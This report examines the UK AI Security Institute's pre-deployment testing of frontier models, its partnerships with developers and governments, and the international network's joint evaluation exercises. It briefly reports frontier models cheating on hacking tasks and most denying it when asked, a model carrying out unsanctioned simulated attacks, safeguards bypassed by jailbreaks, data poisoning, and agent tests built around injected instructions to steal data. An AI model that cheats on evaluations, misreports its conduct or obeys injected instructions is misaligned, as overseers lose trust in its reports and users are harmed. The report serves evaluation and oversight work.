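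| September 2026 | OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra | Carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models |
| December 2026 | OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra | Beat the hardest hacking simulation the institute had built |

Mythos Preview failed the industrial cyber range, one of these simulations, because it got stuck in the part that simulates ordinary office computing. The AI Security Institute therefore warned that the failure did not necessarily mean the model was bad at attacking industrial equipment.

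Digital Today, citing another outlet, reported that GPT-5.5 averaged a 71.4% success rate on the hardest set of separate hacking tasks and Mythos Preview averaged 68.6%. GPT-5.5 finished one task in under 11 minutes that the institute estimated would take a human expert about 12 hours. But the company network in the longer test had no active defences, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. The same limitation applies to the July results, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. These scores don't measure how the models would perform against a company whose security staff were watching and responding.

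The institute's tests are also quickly becoming less useful for comparing models, because a range no longer shows which model is the most capable once several can finish it. In February 2026 the institute estimated that the length of hacking task models could complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need, had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Three months earlier, it had estimated a doubling time of eight months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat the faster trend, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. By 2 December, Kovacs (2026) had reported the success of the two newest OpenAI models in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round*.

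The dates in the table show only when results became public. Unlike the 2025 alignment tests of Claude Opus 4.5, some of these tests may have taken place after the model's release. Developers describe safety testing in system cards, the technical documents they publish with new models. OpenAI, for instance, refers readers to the cards for ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 for more on its biological safeguards. At least one major model, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1, launched without pre-release testing by the institute, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*.

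The overview of DSIT's 2025 to 2026 annual report includes the total of more than 30 tested models and mentions access agreements with "the major frontier developers", but it gives no number for vulnerabilities found or fixed. The best public figure is still OpenAI's "more than a dozen" reports, which covers one company over a few months of 2025.

techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) gives the same total of models for December 2025 and includes open-source models in that total. The institute can test those models without any company's agreement, so the total is not a count of pre-deployment tests either.

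### Can the institute judge its partners?

UK AISI needs the companies' goodwill to see their unreleased models, so it has a reason to avoid embarrassing them. Joint research gives it more to lose, including data, co-authors and working relationships. When Google DeepMind announced its research agreement, Kahn raised the concern that the institute might not stay objective when testing a partner's models.

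Google DeepMind's Isaac replied that the research was "a separate kind of relationship" from the company's other dealings with the institute. He said it concerned future questions more than present models, that the partners would publish their results for anyone to review, and that there was no financial exchange. Kahn noted that Isaac had not directly addressed the effect on objectivity. Publication would let outsiders check the joint research, but not an unpublished safety test. The topics are also closer to current products than Isaac suggested, because companies could use reasoning monitors on models they already sell.

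Under the wider memorandum, Google DeepMind and Google Cloud will explore a "Gemini for Government" offer for departments, and the company will try to develop a version of its Gemini model for England's national curriculum. The British government may therefore buy more from a company whose models one of its directorates tests. DSIT and Google included a conflict-of-interest term, but it covers future government purchasing and does not mention safety tests.

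Institute staff below leadership level also have ties to the companies. According to DSIT's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026), the technical staff include former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and the government's AI recruitment team includes people who used to hire for Google DeepMind. It would be hard to build a competent testing team without such people, but they may find it harder to criticise former colleagues. No public evidence shows that this has happened.

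Public money gives the institute some protection. The 2025 spending review provided £240 million for it, so unlike a commercial auditor, it does not depend on fees from the companies it tests. However, Isaac's assurance about money covers only Google DeepMind's research partnership, and AI companies have contributed to a grant fund the institute runs for alignment research.

The companies see no conflict between close partnership and independent testing. Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments* lists UK AISI, CAISI and the non-profit evaluator METR among the "independent organizations" that have tested the company's models. OpenAI argues that close partnerships strengthen confidence when the partner has the resources and incentive to test rigorously.

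The UK AI Security Institute has written that its tests are not "government safety certificates" and that it never endorses the safety of a model. This makes it harder for a company to present a test as official approval. The institute also wrote that it cannot publish all its results because they often contain sensitive material.

British ministers present closeness to the companies as a strength. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, spoke of working directly with developers to find and fix vulnerabilities before systems come into wide use, Computer Weekly reported. This is a good argument for red-teaming, where both sides want to find the flaws, but it is harder to make for findings that could delay a launch or damage a company's reputation.

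In December 2025 the institute reported that the safeguards on every system it had tested could be bypassed in some way, although they were improving. The following July it disclosed that all five frontier models in a study had cheated on hacking tasks and that most did not admit it when asked, according to *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026). The institute's 2025 study with Anthropic suggested that data poisoning may be easier than experts had believed.

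The best evidence that the AI Security Institute does not keep quiet to protect its access to models dates from September 2026. On 25 September, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) covered reports that the institute would not get to test the two companies' new models. Three days later, the institute still published its finding that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra attacked the software supply chain (tampering with software that other people rely on) more often than earlier OpenAI models did. The institute also disclosed the failed cyber test of 2026 itself and named Anthropic's Mythos 5 in its analysis of the test.

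These examples make it unlikely that bad news was systematically suppressed, but they cannot rule out that a report was softened or a finding went unpublished. The December 2025 report also aggregated its results, so readers could see that protection varied widely between systems but would find it hard to hold any one company responsible. Developers can even use high hacking scores, which fill much of the 2026 record, to show how capable their models are.

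Outsiders could judge the institute's independence better if they knew more about the terms of its access. In their September 2025 accounts, neither the institute nor the companies explained whether a developer can review a finding before publication, or who decides if the developer and the institute disagree. When UK AISI and Google DeepMind announced their research partnership, they did not say whether the staff who work with the company's scientists would also test its models.

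## Agreements and joint tests between pairs of governments

The British and American governments agreed to cooperate on AI safety before CAISI had an agreement with any developer. Their ministers signed an MoU on 1 April 2024, according to UK Parliament's *UK-US Partnership on AI safety research* (2024). The published summary, the UK government's *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024), consists mostly of intentions. The two institutes would develop a shared approach to evaluations, do research together, explore exchanging staff and work with other governments on international standards. They would also share information across all their work, as far as national law and contracts allowed. The only promise with a number in it was to run at least one joint test, on a publicly accessible model.

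The AI Security Institute described the deal in broader terms than the summary, saying it covered access to models and transfers of staff. The summary does not mention access to models, and it mentions only exploring staff exchanges. An institute probably could not pass on an unreleased model without the developer's consent. The summary's reference to contracts presumably covers the terms on which developers grant access.

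Governments can share test results more easily than models. In June 2024 UK AISI tested a near-final version of the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet and gave its results to the American institute, CAISI, according to Anthropic's model card, which the forum post *Claude 3.5 Sonnet* quotes. CAISI signed its own agreement with Anthropic two months later, so it learned about an American model from the British. It may not have learned much, because the post suggests that UK AISI probably had only shallow access, as Anthropic seemed to have kept its techniques for getting past refusals to itself.

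### The joint test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet

By autumn 2024 both institutes had their own access to Anthropic's models and could test the same model before its release. They started with an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released on 22 October. They gave Anthropic their first findings before the release and published a report on 19 November.

In practice, each institute ran its own tests, and they helped each other with methods and interpretation. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* lists four subjects: biology, hacking, software and AI development, and the strength of the model's safeguards. The testers compared the model with the earlier Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview. The table gives the main results, with the best comparison model's score in brackets.

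| Subject | CAISI's tests | UK AISI's tests |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | Similar to the comparison models on multiple-choice research questions, and mostly well below human experts | Not published |
| Hacking | Solved 32.5% of 40 public challenges (35%) | Solved 36% of challenges at "apprentice" level (29%) |
| Software and AI development | Achieved 57% of the best human improvement to machine-learning models (48%) | Solved 66% of software tasks (64%) and 47% of general reasoning tasks (35%) |
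| Safeguards | Public jailbreaks worked in most cases | Public and private jailbreaks worked routinely |

CAISI mostly used public benchmarks, which any laboratory can rerun. UK AISI had privately written or commissioned 32 of its 47 hacking challenges. Private challenges reduce the risk of leaked answers, but outsiders can't check the results, so it was useful to have both kinds in one report.

Without extra software, the upgraded Sonnet was mostly far behind human experts in biology. When CAISI gave it software for analysing biological data, the model beat the experts on questions about DNA and protein sequences. Users could install the same software, so the second result is the better guide to risk.

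Before running the full tests on Sonnet, staff at US AISI and UK AISI, as the institutes then called themselves, ran trial versions on a separate set of tasks (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). They read through the results by hand and fixed whatever had held the model back, such as a confusing prompt. They had tuned their agent software mainly for Sonnet, so its small leads over OpenAI's models mean little. They also spent much less on each task than a human expert would have cost, and a determined user with more money and time might get more out of the model.

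The institutes warned readers not to take the results as a sign that the model was safe or fit for release. They had measured a few capabilities over a short period, and judging whether to release the model would also require estimating how likely people were to misuse it and how much harm they could do.

### The test of o1

The institutes tested OpenAI's o1 in much the same way and published the results on 18 December 2024, 13 days after the model's release. According to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, specialists from the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency advised CAISI on hacking, and specialists from the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security advised it on biology.

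This time the institutes did not report on safeguards, possibly because OpenAI had given them an early version that lacked some of the protections planned for the public one. The early version also made mistakes when using software tools, so staff adapted their agents to help it recover. They cautioned that a version better suited to using tools might score higher.

On hacking, o1 ranked first in the American half of the test but behind the upgraded Sonnet in the British half. CAISI found that o1 solved 45% of its 40 challenges, against 35% for the best comparison model. UK AISI found that o1 solved 36% of apprentice-level challenges, against 46% for Sonnet.

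Both findings are compatible with the institutes' overall view that o1 was about level with existing models. UK AISI had only 13 tasks at apprentice level, which it defined as the skill of someone with one to three years' professional experience, so one extra success raised a model's score by almost eight percentage points. Sonnet's score at this level was 36% in the November report and 46% in December. The technical report on o1, by US AISI and UK AISI (2024), gives two figures for o1 at this level, 46% in the opening summary and 36% in the detailed results.

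O1's lead in the American tests is somewhat firmer, because all the models faced the same challenges and o1 solved every one that any other model solved, plus three more. The standard error on each score was about eight points, so a ten-point gap could easily have been chance if the models had faced separate samples of challenges. The three extra challenges were all in cryptography, so the result is weak evidence about hacking in general.

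The way the institutes counted successes also affects these figures. A model got ten attempts at each challenge, and a single success was enough. If its chance of success on each attempt is *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance that it gets credit is

1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁰.

A model with a 10% chance per attempt would get credit about 65% of the time. This is a sensible way to measure hacking ability, because an attacker can often try repeatedly and knows when an attack has worked, but it does not show that the model is reliable. o1 succeeded about 35% of the time on the American challenges when averaged over single attempts, rather than 45%.

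The developers did not have to share the results with their customers. OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024) mentions that the two institutes had tested a version of the model but leaves out what they found. Customers could not see the results until the institutes published them.

### UK–US testing after 2024

These scores are now out of date. In late 2024 the upgraded Sonnet could solve about a third of the British apprentice-level challenges. In July 2026 the best American models completed on average 28.5 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company. NIST estimates that the full attack would take a human expert about 20 hours.

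The institutes had hoped to follow the Sonnet test with longer ones after the model's release. The AI Security Institute's list of posts shows no such follow-up, and no joint pre-deployment test of an American model after o1. The two bodies kept working together, and both spent part of 2025 testing Anthropic's and OpenAI's safeguards by attacking them. They may also have tested later models jointly without publishing the results.

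The governments rewrote the terms of the partnership in September 2025, as part of a wider technology agreement. According to the White House's *President Trump Signs Technology Prosperity Deal with United Kingdom* (2025), the deal "strengthens and refocuses" the relationship between the institutes. The new wording focuses on promoting "secure AI innovation". The institutes are to work towards best practice in measurement and standards, improve their understanding of the most advanced models, and exchange staff. The 2025 text does not repeat the promise of a joint test from the 2024 summary.

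Under the text of the deal, the White House's *Memorandum of Understanding Between the Government of the United States of America* and the British government, ministers would set up a working group within six months of the deal's start and review progress within twelve. But the start depends on "substantive progress" in carrying out a separate trade deal, which was slow to come. Kirkwood (2026), in *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions*, writes that the technology deal stalled almost immediately over food rules, online safety law and Britain's tax on digital services. Talks restarted in February 2026, but the revival was still partial by late October.

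The two institutes' new agreement therefore depended on the outcome of a dispute over farm products and taxes. This seems to have done little practical harm. The 2025 memorandum does not affect existing agreements between the governments, so the 2024 MoU presumably still applied. The institutes published their joint assessment of Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 on 23 July 2026, while the technology deal was still unresolved.

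Moonshot had released Kimi K3 only a week earlier and had not yet published its weights. The testers could run only some of their hacking tests because of how the company hosted the model. In the simulated company attack, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average. This was well behind the best American models but ahead of the strongest open-weight model for hacking that June, GLM-5.2, which reached step 11. Kimi K3 finished the attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying. The simulated network had no defenders, so the result suggests a threat mainly to small, poorly protected companies.

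The institutes seem to have worked together more closely than in 2024. That year they labelled each result as British or American, but they published the Kimi K3 results under both names and combined scores using a method from CAISI's earlier reports. Their published joint tests had also moved from unreleased American models to a Chinese one that the public could already use.

British access to unreleased American models lapsed in September 2026 at the White House's request. The White House later reversed the request, according to a Telegraph report carried by The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The published summary of the 2024 MoU does not commit either government to letting developers share models with the other's institute.

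### The agreements with Australia and Canada

In April 2026 Liz Kendall, the British technology secretary, said Britain would work on AI security with other "middle powers", such as France, Germany and Canada. The aim was to help shape a technology that the United States and China dominate, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). She said many countries wanted to learn from UK AISI, which had drawn attention that month with its test of Claude Mythos Preview.

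Australia signed an MoU with Britain on 25 May. Its institute was still being set up, according to the Australian Government's *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026). Canada and Britain had first announced cooperation between their institutes in May 2024, in the Government of Canada's *Joint ministerial statement between Canada and the UK on advancing artificial intelligence safety*, and renewed the partnership on 13 October 2026.

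The table compares the published terms of the 2024 agreement with the United States and the 2026 agreements with Australia and Canada. The terms for Australia come from the Australian overview and the UK government's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks*, and those for Canada come from the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026).

| Term | United States, April 2024 | Australia, May 2026 | Canada, October 2026 |
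|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Share across all activities, within laws and contracts | Share information on new capabilities and risks | Hold regular exchanges, and use Five Eyes channels for sensitive reports |
| Evaluation methods | Develop a shared approach, including infrastructure and processes | Share best practice and research ways to measure and test risks | Exchange methods and best practice |
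| Staff exchange | "Explore" | "Open the door", in the British account only | "Explore" |
| Joint tests | At least one, on a public model | No specific promise | "Explore" coordinated evaluations |
| Standards | Work with other governments on international standards | Develop international best practice and support the Network | Develop compatible standards and choose priorities for international ones |
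| Deadlines or money | None | None | None |

The joint test in the American column is the only specific output in the table. The Australian and Canadian partners could meet most of their commitments with a few meetings a year, and an outsider would find it hard to show that they had broken one. Such loose terms are normal for an MoU, and there are reasons for them. Australia could hardly have promised a set number of joint tests before it had a working institute, and a list of tests agreed in May 2026 might have been out of date by the autumn. But Canada and Britain had been partners for more than two years and could have named a first project.

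The Canadian agreement includes an ambitious promise to make British and Canadian AI security standards compatible, so that each country can recognise practices that meet the other's standards. If this works, a developer could satisfy both governments with one set of tests, which would make cooperation cheaper for the company. It would also give the two countries more influence together than either has alone. They have not yet said which standards they mean.

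The mention of Five Eyes channels is also new. Five Eyes is an intelligence alliance of Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand and the United States, and its members already have secure ways to exchange secrets. UK AISI could not send a detailed description of a model's weak points by ordinary email, but it could use a secure channel. It may still need the developer's permission to share what it learned under a confidentiality agreement.

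Britain has looser arrangements with other countries. UK AISI announced a research collaboration with Inria, France's national computing research institute, in February 2024. In the UK government's *UK-Japan Frontier Technology Partnership*, Britain and Japan promise to deepen cooperation between their institutes through the Network. Britain and Germany issued a joint statement on research, testing and international standards on 30 June 2026, which Government Technology describes in *UK and Germany to work together on AI Security*. Germany had decided to create its own institute only on 8 June, according to *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* (Pralle, Frei and colleagues, 2026).

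### What partners can do without the developers

Anthropic and OpenAI are American companies, and Google DeepMind is based in London but has an American owner, so the US government can put pressure on all three in ways that the British, Canadian and Australian governments cannot. An MoU between governments does not change this. The joint tests of 2024 were possible because the developers had given each institute access, and a partner without such access could not have taken part on the same terms.

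Although the United States hosts the leading developers, UK AISI started testing earlier, had a much larger budget and supplied some of the tools. For the o1 test, CAISI adapted its public hacking challenges to run on agents based on Inspect, the British software. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that several other national institutes also use Inspect. A country can therefore influence how others test the leading companies' models without hosting those companies.

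Australia and Canada's position relative to Britain is similar to Britain's relative to the United States. UK AISI has access to unreleased models that they may lack, so they can expect it to share mostly methods, general warnings and whatever results the developers allow. This is still very useful to a new institute like Australia's, which can start with working software and avoid mistakes the British made in 2024, such as drawing conclusions from too few tasks.

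Open-weight models are the easiest for such partners to test together. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro were about as good at hacking as the best closed models of four to seven months before. An Australian or Canadian team can therefore test the best open models to learn roughly what the best closed models could do half a year earlier. The results would come too late to influence a closed model's launch, but they would help a government decide how to protect its hospitals and power stations, since attackers can download the same open models.

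Britain's gains are less obvious. Its newest partners have little testing experience, and each partnership takes time from UK AISI's small technical staff, which Cavanaugh and Camilleri warn against overstretching. They also think Britain is well placed to act as an honest broker on technical questions, because its institute belongs to neither AI superpower. This role is more credible if other countries use the same methods and have helped to develop them. Partners can also contribute in ways other than testing. Canada, for example, helps fund alignment research through a British-led programme.

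### Results so far

The partnership with the United States has produced the most by far: two published tests of unreleased models, the assessment of Kimi K3, and the work on Anthropic's and OpenAI's safeguards. This is more than the one joint test the partners promised in 2024.

The newer partnerships have produced little public work. The AI Security Institute's list of posts up to 26 October 2026 includes the announcement of the Australian agreement but no two-country study with Australia, Canada or Germany, although the institute has tested models with larger groups of countries through the Network. It would be unfair to expect much from the Australian partnership after five months or the German one after four. But Canada has been a partner since 2024, and in October 2026 the UK and Canadian governments were still exploring staff exchanges and coordinated tests.

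Staff exchanges are hard to trace, even between Britain and the United States. In 2024 the two governments agreed to explore them, and in 2025 they listed them again among their aims, but neither announcement gives a number, a date or a budget. A few people may have moved between the institutes without a public announcement.

The exchange of unpublished results is even harder to assess. UK AISI did not publish its biology findings on Sonnet or o1. CAISI probably saw them, because the institutes helped each other interpret their tests. The terms of UK AISI's access to the models determine whether Australia or Canada would see similar findings today, and neither the institute nor the developers have published those terms in full.

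## Joint testing exercises of the international network

UK AISI and CAISI also compare methods within an international network of ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Gina Raimondo, then the US commerce secretary, launched the network at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, according to CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), and the members first met in San Francisco that November. In December 2025, around a meeting in San Diego, they changed its name from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator.

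Between November 2024 and July 2025 the Network published three joint testing exercises. The institutes mainly wanted to learn how to test together, rather than to rate the models, and they played down the scores each time. But the exercises are good evidence on whether test scores from different countries are comparable.

### The pilot of November 2024

CAISI, UK AISI and Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran the pilot in October and November 2024, and their technical staff met weekly. They tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta, on three public benchmarks. GSM8K consists of school mathematics problems. SQuAD2.0 tests reading and includes questions that the passage does not answer, to see whether the model invents an answer. MMMLU tests a model in fourteen languages. The teams used two software platforms, the UK's Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot, partly to find out how well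 the two could work together.

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) acknowledged in its pilot report that the mathematics and reading tests were probably too easy to tell good models apart. That hardly mattered for finding errors in the testing, because when a strong model does badly on an easy test, the testers have reason to check their own work first.

In the mathematics test, all three teams showed the model eight solved examples and asked it to write out its reasoning. The American team, CAISI, and the Singaporean team used the same eight examples, but the model scored 96.4% in CAISI's test and 89.9% in Singapore's.

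The three teams shared their code and logs, read the transcripts together and found that differences in answer extraction and token limits explained the gap. A marking program has to find the final answer in a page of working. If the right answer is 18 and the model ends with "she earns $18 a day", a program that looks for a bare number after a set phrase will miss it and mark the answer wrong. The model also loses the mark if its working runs past the token limit, because the software cuts it off before it gets to the answer. Once these differences were removed, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%.

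The correction cut the model's apparent error rate from 10.1% to 3.8%. GSM8K's standard test set has 1,319 questions, so the result changed on about 83 of them. More than 60% of the mistakes that Singapore first recorded therefore came from the test set-up rather than the model's mathematics.

| Team | Mathematics, % correct | Reading, F1 score | Set-up for the reading test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 96.2 (89.9 before correction) | 77.5 | Four examples, basic instructions |
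| UK | 94.8 | 73.3 | No examples, basic instructions |
| US | 96.4 | 82.7 | No examples, written reasoning, detailed instructions |

The reading scores differ for another reason. Nobody had made a mistake. The teams had deliberately written different prompts to see how much the wording mattered, and CAISI had spent extra time improving its own. The F1 score combines precision *P*, the share of the words in the model's answer that match the reference answer, with recall *R*, the share of the reference answer's words that the model gave:

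F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*).

If the reference answer is "Paris" and the model writes "It is Paris", *R* is 1 but *P* is only 1/3, so the model scores only 0.5 for a correct answer. Detailed instructions can therefore raise the score just by making the model's answers shorter. They may also improve its reading comprehension. The pilot can't separate these effects, because CAISI's set-up differed from the British one in both the instructions and the use of written reasoning.

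A gap between two models' scores means much less when a different team tested each model than when one team tested both in the same way. The pilot produced a gap of about 10 points with a single model. If Britain had reported 73 for one model and the United States 83 for another, a minister reading both reports would conclude that the second model was better, even though differences in testing alone could account for the gap. Many real differences between competing models are smaller than this, including those between DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 on three of CAISI's benchmarks.

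Only CAISI ran the language test. The model did best in English and much worse in languages with less training data, such as Yoruba and Swahili. But CAISI gave it worked examples in English even when the questions were in other languages, which may have widened the gap. The members concluded that native speakers should help prepare such tests.

### Ten languages and two kinds of grader

Singapore, Japan and the UK led the second exercise, which the Network presented in Paris on 11 and 12 February 2025. The main part tested whether safeguards that work in English also work in Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. The full report, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026), covers two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, but anonymises their results as Model A and Model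 B.

The English test set had 699 prompts on privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaking. The institutes translated these or checked machine translations, producing more than 6,000 new prompts. Singapore ran the tests in all ten languages. Australia repeated the Mandarin test and Japan repeated the Japanese test, each on its own systems. An AI model graded every response as acceptable or not, and then staff at the institutes graded the responses in the languages they knew.

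Human graders, whose grades took precedence, found Model A's responses acceptable 85.1% of the time on average and Model B's 73.7%. Safeguards were usually a little weaker in other languages than in English, by up to 10 or 15 points. Privacy was an exception, as both models did worse in English than in their best other language. Jailbreaking was the weakest category. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one of the models handled only about half of the jailbreaking prompts acceptably.

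The AI grader disagreed with the human graders on 18.9% of the Japanese responses, 15.0% of the Telugu, 10.6% of the Mandarin and no more than 5% of the English. The most common disagreement was over responses that began with a warning and then helped anyway, which the AI grader accepted because of the warning. In one case, a user who had a lock of a named man's hair asked about testing its DNA. The model explained what the test would need and recommended legal advice. The AI grader accepted this response, but the human grader rejected it because the detail seemed to encourage the user.

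The effect of the choice of grader on the overall score depends on the direction of the disagreements. Responses that only the AI grader accepts raise its score relative to the human grader's, and responses that only the human accepts lower it. If the two kinds are equally common, they cancel out and the scores are the same. If all the disagreements go one way, the Japanese scores differ by 18.9 points. An institute that relied on an AI grader could then find no weakness in Japanese where an institute with human graders found a large one. Because the error varies by language, the AI grader could also hide or create a gap between English and another language as large as those found in this exercise.

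Human grading also has problems. Canada's team translated its Cantonese prompts for readers in Hong Kong but judged the responses by the law and customs that apply to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. One copyright prompt involved T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, which had been out of copyright in Canada since 2016, so the test no longer measured what it was meant to. Better software won't solve this, because the same request can be unlawful in one member country and harmless in another.

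The results also come from a single run per language, and most languages had few graders. Vij and colleagues say both models have 20 to 30 billion parameters. That fits Gemma 2, but the open versions of Mistral Large have 123 billion, so anyone repeating the test would first have to ask the institutes which model they used.

Britain led a smaller part of the exercise, on hacking. UK AISI ran Mistral Large on Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges, and on a much larger French benchmark, with ten attempts at every task. Japan and South Korea supplied translations. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) reported no scores for this part, but it did report that the members spent less time reconciling results than in November because they had agreed on their prompts beforehand and all used Inspect.

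### Testing AI agents

The Network published its third exercise on 17 July 2025, alongside a meeting in Vancouver, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). This time the institutes tested AI agents. Singapore led a part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and UK AISI led a part on hacking. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* calls the exercise the largest that Network members had run.

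The fraud and leaks part had 156 tasks and 132 simulated tools in each of nine languages. Hindi was new, and Cantonese and Malay were no longer included. France and Kenya contributed tasks, and Kenya wrote ten of its own on phishing, impersonation and similar frauds. In some tasks, the user asked for something harmful. In others, the request was innocent, but a file or website contained a hidden instruction to steal data or money. A third group tested for carelessness. In one of these, the user asked the agent to post some tweets from a file, one of which contained a password.

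*Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Model A, a large closed model, passed about 46% of the tasks on average across languages, while Model B, a smaller open one, passed about 23%. Their best scores in any language were 57% and 35%, respectively. These scores are far below the chat scores in the second exercise, although the two exercises used different models and tasks.

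An agent could fail a task without doing anything dangerous, either by refusing an innocent request or by being unable to operate the tools. In English, about 30% of the innocent tasks failed because the agent could not carry them out. The Canadian team's work on Farsi shows that trouble with tools can also make an agent look safer than it is. Model B did eight points better in Farsi than in English on tasks about sensitive information. When the Canadians read the transcripts, they found that the agent did better because it was less able to use the tools it needed to do harm, not because it was more careful. They expect models to become less safe in Farsi as their command of the language improves.

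Translating the agent tests was harder than translating chat tests because the agents' tools were written in code. If a translator changed a customer's name in the task but not in the tool, the agent searched for a name that the tool did not contain. Teams also adapted content to local settings. Singapore's Hindi version, for instance, replaced the Kenyan payment service M-Pesa with India's Airtel Money.

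The AI graders were less reliable than before. One disagreed with the human graders on about 23% of the tasks on average, and the other on about 28%. In most languages they were too lenient. Some agents started a harmful task and then paused to ask the user a question. The human graders failed them for starting, while some AI graders passed them because they had not finished.

### What changing the settings did

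In the hacking part, UK AISI, the EU's AI Office and Australia ran two open models on Cybench and on Intercode, an easier set of 79 tasks. They then changed one setting at a time. The choice of benchmark had the largest effect by far. In one baseline test, Model E succeeded in 67.5% of attempts on Intercode and 10.5% on Cybench, so a hacking score means little unless the tester names the benchmark. Changing the prompt or removing one of the agent's tools made no significant difference overall.

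Temperature did make a difference. This setting controls how often a model departs from its most likely next token. The model gives each possible token a score *z*, and at temperature *T* it picks token *i* with a probability proportional to

exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*).

If one token scores two points higher than another, the model is about 38 times as likely to choose it at a temperature of 0.55, but only about 6 times as likely at 1.15. When the temperature was raised from 0.55 to 1.15, Model E tried more than twice as many distinct actions on Intercode, and its average score fell by 39%.

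Model F's results barely changed, probably because it had two further settings that discard unlikely tokens at any temperature. Model E had neither setting switched on. Two institutes can therefore both report a temperature of 1.0 and still be running different tests if these settings differ. The closing summary mistakenly reverses the detailed results, describing Model F's accuracy as falling and Model E as unaffected, so an evaluator who relied on it would adjust the wrong model. UK AISI repeated the error in its shorter account.

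The teams gave each attempt a budget of 2.5 million tokens. Doubling the budget produced almost no extra successes, although Model E ran out of tokens in about 81% of its failed Cybench attempts. The model was repeating itself, and it continued to do so when given more tokens. A larger budget may help stronger models, which can make better use of it.

Some of the tasks were also faulty. The instructions for one Intercode task named a file "encrypt.txt" when the real file was "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail. In another task, neither agent could download a file that a person could open in a web browser. A keyword search found signs of problems like these in 40% of Model F's failures on Intercode and 13% of Model E's. The agents could still have solved the tasks in other ways, but an institute that fixed the faults would probably get higher scores than one that did not.

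The Network did not announce a fourth exercise in its accounts of its later meetings in San Diego and Seoul. Singapore and South Korea have run a further test of agents without the other members. Singapore AISI describes it in *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (2026).

### Whether the United States took part

CAISI helped to lead the pilot, but the full reports on the second and third exercises list nine participants, which are all the network's members except the United States. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources lists the same nine in *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) and in its page on the third exercise, *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025).

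The lists don't fully show who contributed to the second exercise. The summary that the Network presented in Paris in February 2025 credits the US, among others, with "input and analysis" on the hacking part. The later report by Vij and colleagues covers only the work on languages, so both documents can be right. CAISI seems to have helped with the hacking results but not with the rest.

There is less sign of American involvement in the third exercise. Seah and colleagues say they used CAISI's version of Cybench and the agents that came with it, which anyone can download. Japan AISI's *Evaluation reports for the 2nd and 3rd joint testing exercise* refers to ten countries as participants, but this is more likely a count of the Network's members than evidence of an American role.

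The United States stayed in the Network. CAISI hosted the San Diego meeting in December 2025, and NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) describes CAISI as the Network's founder. The shared laboratory work, however, seems to have lapsed. The pilot is still the only Network exercise in which CAISI published its scores next to those of other members. Nobody has made the same comparison for American tests of agents or of safeguards in other languages, the areas where the other nine members found the most problems. CAISI's work with UK AISI partly fills this gap, but it does not help Kenya or Japan find out why their results differ from American ones.

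### Agreed practices and open questions

On 13 February 2026 the Network published eight practices on which its members agree, as UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* sets out:

- Decide what an evaluation is for before designing or running it.
- Describe the methods so that, in principle, others can repeat the work.
- Choose whether to measure a model's best performance or its ordinary performance, and set up the test to match.
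- Check the quality of the results, for instance by reading transcripts, even when resources are short.
- Report each evaluation separately.
- Make the main findings clear to people who are not specialists.
- State the uncertainty, and design tests whose results hold outside the laboratory.
- Consider other languages and cultures.

Several of these come directly from the exercises. The third describes the disagreement over the reading test, and the fourth describes how the teams found the marking error in mathematics. They are general enough that few evaluators would object to them, and two institutes could follow all eight and still choose different prompts, token limits and graders.

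The members also listed five unresolved questions. By their meeting in Seoul in July 2026, three institutes had published papers on them, which the AI Security Institute summarised.

| Open question, February 2026 | Follow-up by July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Should a test rest on a theory of how the ability it measures could lead to harm? | None announced |
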